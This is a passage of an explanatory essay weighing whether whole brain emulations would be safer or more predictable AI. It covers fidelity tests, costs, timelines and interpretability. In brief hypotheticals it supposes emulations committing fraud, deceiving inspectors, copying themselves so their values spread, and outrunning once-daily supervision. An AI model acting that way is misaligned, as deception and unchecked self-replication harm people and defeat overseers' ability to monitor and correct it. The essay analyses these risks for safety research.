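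Even then, the proof would assume that the equations include everything that matters. If signals also travel by neuropeptides or electrical synapses that the simulation lacks, a guarantee that holds for the simulation could fail for the animal. Checking for this would take perturbation experiments on living animals, which could make such an error less likely but not rule it out.

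## Whether an emulated brain would be a more predictable AI

Supporters of whole brain emulation argue that a computer copy of a particular person would behave much as that person does, so people would know more about it in advance than they know about other kinds of AI. They rarely promise a proof that it would be safe. To make such a copy, technicians would preserve a brain, image it down to its synapses, reconstruct the wiring, supply the missing physiology and run the result on a computer. Nobody has done this convincingly even for *C. elegans*.

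### The case for emulation

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, writes in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that with an emulation, "we kinda know what we're getting". An emulation of a kind and fairly clever person should also be kind and fairly clever, whereas an AI built another way could have alien motives and unknown abilities. Byrnes imagines many emulations working on AI safety for what would feel to them like centuries. Governments could also allow emulations and ban all other artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can.

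The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, has held workshops on the idea. Its *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", where "aligned", in AI safety, roughly means having goals compatible with what people want. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that a working group at the next meeting suggested emulations could be "aligned by default" and also have superhuman abilities.

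Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They think a detailed simulation of a human brain may be more likely to have human values and emotions, and that if it fails, it may fail in human ways. People could then judge it with the intuitions they already use for one another. Only a small proportion of the systems that could behave intelligently would be safe, and Mineault and colleagues suggest that data from brains and bodies might steer developers towards them. They say this premise still needs careful examination.

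All of these statements rely on the copy resembling an original whom people already know. Predicting the copy this way requires it to be accurate but doesn't require understanding how the brain works, just as you can often guess how an old friend will take bad news without knowing any neuroscience.

Supporters also argue that a simulated brain is predictable because researchers can inspect every part of it. This argument from transparency is easy to confuse with the argument from resemblance. Inspection helps only if somebody can interpret what it reveals, which might be impossible even for a perfect copy of a friend's brain. The simulated brain need not resemble anyone's, so researchers might completely understand one that behaves like nobody they have ever met.

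### What a perfect copy would leave uncertain

Even a perfect copy would be only as predictable as a person. Mineault and colleagues point out that humans wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and that a naive copy would reproduce these weaknesses along with the strengths. Copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would not solve the problem, because it raises hard questions about identity and values. They would rather copy selected properties, such as the robustness of human perception and the capacity to cooperate. That may be wise, but it greatly weakens the argument from resemblance, since nobody has experience of a mind with only those properties.

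The copy would not do exactly what the original would have done either. If the brain is as chaotic as the simulated cortex described earlier, the two would diverge within a fraction of a second. Mineault and colleagues compare this with forecasting, which can predict the weather in detail for a few days but only the climate after that. To judge behaviour over longer periods, they suggest an "embodied Turing test", in which a judge decides whether a virtual animal behaves like real ones in a range of environments, including some it was not trained in.

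Passing such a test would be good evidence about typical behaviour but weak evidence about rare acts. Some people who have been honest for decades commit fraud when they get the chance. A copy that did the same would still be within the range of human behaviour, so it could pass the test and be dangerous.

We also know people from how they behave in ordinary life, and an emulation's life would be far from ordinary. It would know that it was a copy and that its owners could pause, duplicate or delete it. Its body would be simulated or robotic. Byrnes notes that an adult brain has learned to control a real body and may be poorly suited to anything else, although people do adapt to paralysis. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), which calls the safety case for emulation "weak", doubts that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in these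 circumstances. Nobody can check this against the person's past, because that person was never in a similar situation.

Some uses of emulations also depend on running them much faster than a living brain. The same analysis estimates that one emulation would need around 20,000 AI processors just to hold its synapses in memory, and that this many would take about 11 microseconds to calculate each 0.1-millisecond step of every neuron's activity. At five times human speed, the computer would have 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves some time for the processors to exchange signals. At ten times, it would have only 10 microseconds, less than the calculation alone takes.

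An emulation running at five times human speed would take 20 years to do a century of thinking. Renting the processors for that long would cost about $7 billion per emulation, at the $40,000 an hour the analysis assumes. Better chips may change these figures, but for now the plan of letting emulations think for centuries looks impractical. The figures also make it less likely that an emulation would think too fast for people to supervise, although someone who checked on it once a day would still leave it alone for five days of its own time.

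Owners could edit an emulation as well as speed it up. Byrnes mentions keeping a person's innate drives but greatly enlarging the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, though he isn't sure this would be possible or safe. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* is more pessimistic. Antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and changing one amino acid in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. Making someone much more intelligent would be a far larger change, so the original person's past behaviour would be a poor guide to how the edited emulation would behave.

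Finally, a population of emulations could change even if no individual did. Rao reports that Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford raised this problem at the 2024 workshop. Avramidou argued that a successful emulation would start with human values, so nobody would have to specify them, but that natural selection could then act on emulations. Suppose that one of 1,000 emulations is willing to copy itself every month, as are all its copies, and the others never copy themselves. After ten months, it and its copies number 1,024 and the others 999, so most emulations now have the values of that one original. Avramidou suggested designing the environment so that selection favours emulations that cooperate with humans.

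### Errors in the copy

A real emulation would contain errors, and the most serious might take hours or days to appear. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that an emulation needs. Scientists know fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs from moment to moment, but much less about how neurons and synapses change as a person learns, sleeps or comes under stress. Those changes are hard to study because the microscopes that show individual synapses in enough detail require dead tissue, so nobody can use them to follow a synapse from one day to the next.

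Most current simulations avoid the problem by keeping connection strengths fixed. A human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories. According to the analysis, an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would probably resemble someone on long-term medication, recognisably the same person but with altered emotions, learning and personality. With larger errors, the result could be "effectively drunk or insane".

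Byrnes worries most about errors in the emulation's innate drives. On his theory, the cortex and a few other regions learn, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the drives that make pain unpleasant and company welcome. If researchers worked out the cortex first and got the drives wrong, the emulation might be as clever as the original person but lack whatever made that person safe. Byrnes suggests that researchers could run such an emulation for about a minute, ask it what feels wrong and use the answer to correct the drives. They would find it hard to know how far to trust the answer, though, because it would come from the faulty emulation.

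Engineers could also fill gaps in their knowledge by training the unknown parts until the emulation behaves correctly, much as Lappalainen and colleagues did with the fly's motion vision. Critics of emulation research object that this weakens the argument from resemblance, because training finds a mechanism that works, which may not be the one humans have. The emulation might behave like the original for half a minute and then diverge as its non-human way of learning took effect. Training can make even the wrong brain appear right, as it did when a fly body walked with a worm's connectome.

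Such gaps may be unavoidable. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a review of the field, calls a lack of data the most fundamental limitation on models of the human brain. Researchers may eventually map the brain's structure, but the report predicts that physical and ethical constraints will always prevent them from recording individual cells throughout a living human brain. Modellers would therefore have to extrapolate from animals. The report recommends starting with small animals and combining their connectomes with whole-brain recordings and perturbation experiments to learn how to infer function from labelled structure in larger brains.

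Money and time are further obstacles. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, put the cost of a mouse connectome at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Mineault and colleagues cite a later estimate of $7 million per brain, after $10 million for equipment, if protein labels that identify each neuron make proofreading unnecessary. Schons, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, optimistically expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, though the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* interprets this as a forecast of a generic human brain with fixed connection strengths. Such a brain would not support the argument from resemblance, which requires a copy of a particular person.

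### What neuroscientists think about memory and structure

A copy of a particular person must include that person's memories, so it matters whether a brain's structure is enough to recover them. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists on this question, both memory specialists and others. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. But the respondents did not agree on which physical features are essential, or at what scale.

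The researchers also asked for the probability that someone could, in theory, extract at least some long-term memories from a static record of a brain's structure. The median answer was about 40%, and individual answers varied widely. The median was similar when they asked whether the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to create a successful emulation.

These results are compatible, because a neuroscientist can believe that synaptic strengths store memories and still doubt that an image shows how strong each synapse is. The question was also only about memories, and recovering a few of them is much easier than recovering a personality.

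A survey like this shows what specialists believe and how much they disagree, but not how the brain stores memories. The respondents were also judging an experiment that nobody has done on a human brain. Still, they disagree so widely that anyone who presents structure as obviously sufficient, or obviously insufficient, is going beyond what the field as a whole accepts.

### Using tests to decide how much detail is enough

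Emulations need not include every molecule, but nobody knows what engineers can safely leave out. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose to settle this by testing behaviour. They assume that emulation is possible and consider how to choose between versions of it. Each version involves many compromises:

| Choice | Benefit of more detail | Cost |
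|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on tracing neurons | fewer missing connections | more computing time, with smaller and smaller gains |
| Number of compartments in each model neuron | electrical responses closer to a real neuron's | more computation |
| Shorter time steps | a closer match to the equations | half the step, twice the computation |
| More digits for each stored value | finer differences between synapses | more memory for every synapse |

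Some of these choices would affect who the emulation is. If synapses store memories, software that misses a connection could erase or distort a memory, so a cheaper reconstruction might leave the emulation with amnesia. Errors too small to notice individually could also add up to a large effect.

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely the model's behaviour matches that of the original person, or of a typical brain. They would measure it by testing the simulated network's activity and the emulated person's skills in many areas. Engineers would then look for the version with the highest fidelity that a given budget allows. If the budget allowed either shorter time steps or more compartments, nobody could say beforehand which would help more, so the engineers would build both versions, give them the same tests and keep the one whose scores were closer to the person's.

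This is a sensible way to turn a vague question about realism into one that experiments can answer. It also fits the argument from resemblance well, since testers need not understand why a version passes. But scanning destroys the brain, so the person would have to take all the tests beforehand. They would need to take them several times, because people's scores vary from day to day and a copy can't be expected to match them more closely than they match themselves.

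Linssen and Koene accept that combining the results into one overall measure of fidelity is harder, and that people will weigh its parts differently. One customer might care most about memories and another about reasoning speed, while a safety regulator would care most about honesty and self-control. Linssen and Koene want legal and ethical standards to include a minimum set of tests.

The harder problem is that a test only shows how an emulation behaves under the test's conditions. Linssen and Koene note that how a model is built cannot guarantee useful predictions outside the context it was made for. They expect models that include more of the real mechanism to cope better with new situations. This is plausible, but the mouse cortex model that best matched ordinary recordings was not the best at predicting the effects of interventions. Tests of emulations should therefore include disturbances,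 such as lack of sleep, strong temptation or a simulated drug with known effects.

Koene wants researchers to begin with simple systems whose correct answers they already know. Rao says his ultimate goal is a model of one particular animal that reproduces its memory. Such a model would be much better evidence for the argument from resemblance than any virtual fly so far, because it would show that the model had captured an individual and not just a species.

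### Reading an emulated brain

The argument from transparency is right that an emulated brain would be easy to inspect. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes emulation as combining biological realism with the ease of manipulating a computer model. At the 2024 workshop, Patrick Mineault said that virtual brains would let researchers observe every state, repeat any run and remove any part. The owner of an emulation would have the same access that a developer has to a language model, even if the emulation's parameters were wrong for the person being emulated.

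Researchers had complete access to the 6502 chip and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but neither was easy to explain. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, roughly a thousand times the number of weights in GPT-3, and the brain's connections change as it runs.

A brain might still be easier to interpret than an artificial network of the same size, because researchers already know something about its parts. Neurologists have studied the effects of damage to particular areas for more than a century, and many cell types have known properties. However, this knowledge mostly concerns broad functions, such as speech or movement, and an inspector could not use it to tell whether an emulated person was planning to deceive someone.

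Mineault and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability might one day help people understand and steer simulations of whole brains, though they call this speculative. If so, emulations would need interpretability research rather than replace it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* goes further, arguing that people have much greater visibility into language models than they would have into an emulation, and will have spent far more effort on designing and testing the models. That seems right for current tools, which researchers developed for artificial networks.

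Ethics also limits how far perturbation tests on an emulation could go. Linssen and Koene expect a successful emulation to be conscious and potentially to have a claim to human rights, and the Foresight Institute lists mistreatment of conscious emulations among its concerns. Silencing parts of such a mind thousands of times, or placing copies of it in staged emergencies to see what they do, might be seriously wrong. This objection becomes stronger as the copy becomes more successful, so the two arguments for emulation partly conflict.

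### Partial emulations

Some opponents of emulation research think it would probably do harm, even though a finished emulation would be valuable. They expect neuroscientists to learn how to simulate the brain gradually, perhaps one cell type, region or learning rule at a time. A whole emulation is still far off if simulations of parts of the brain lack the abilities that make human intelligence powerful. Once these simulations have some of those abilities, AI developers can use the discoveries to build something that is not a copy of anyone. Developers could therefore have the dangerous abilities before anyone has emulated a whole person, which is the step that is supposed to provide safety. A single secret project could in theory avoid this, but it would have to prevent leaks for many years.

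Participants in the 2023 workshop had similar concerns, though the Foresight Institute reports that earlier discussions had reached no consensus. Byrnes accepts much of the argument. He thinks that anyone who understands the brain well enough to emulate it also understands it well enough to build brain-like AGI, and that somebody would probably build the AGI first.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds a much smaller effect. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to current progress in AI. This only partly answers the opponents, who worry about a project that succeeds, because the estimate averages over many projects that would achieve little and so do little harm or good.

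According to the same analysis, emulations would probably arrive too late to help. It forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Even with AGI to speed up the research, a human emulation would probably take at least another year, because cultured neurons need months to mature and researchers would have to test the method on mice. Emulations would then matter mainly if governments had agreed to pause other AI. The analysis gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and a 10% chance that such a pause is possible if they are, or a 1% chance of both. These are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

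A review of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggests that an AI could also study an emulation to infer human values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* replies that language models already contain a detailed picture of human values, and that researchers can study living people without destroying their brains. This reply is convincing for values that people can express or show in experiments, but less convincing for the mechanisms that produce those values, which neither a conversation nor a language model reveals.

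Those mechanisms are the main reason Byrnes supports mapping brains, whether or not anyone builds an emulation. He expects a map of the cortex to show mostly what a brain has learned, and only indirectly how it learns, so it should not help AI developers much. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of specialised circuits, including those behind human social instincts, and biologists have studied few of them closely. If engineers have to give a brain-like AI drives of its own, they would benefit from knowing how human compassion works. Opponents reply that nobody can reliably predict which discoveries will speed up AI, and that researchers have often underestimated this risk.

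Simulations based on fly connectomes have done best on specialised circuits, such as those for feeding and grooming, which gives Byrnes's proposal some support. But they have done worse where neuropeptides matter, and the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, so Byrnes hopes for maps that also show which neurons release and detect them. He also suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. A map of a human hypothalamus could suggest which neurons produce compassion, but researchers could not freely switch those neurons on and off in living people to test this.
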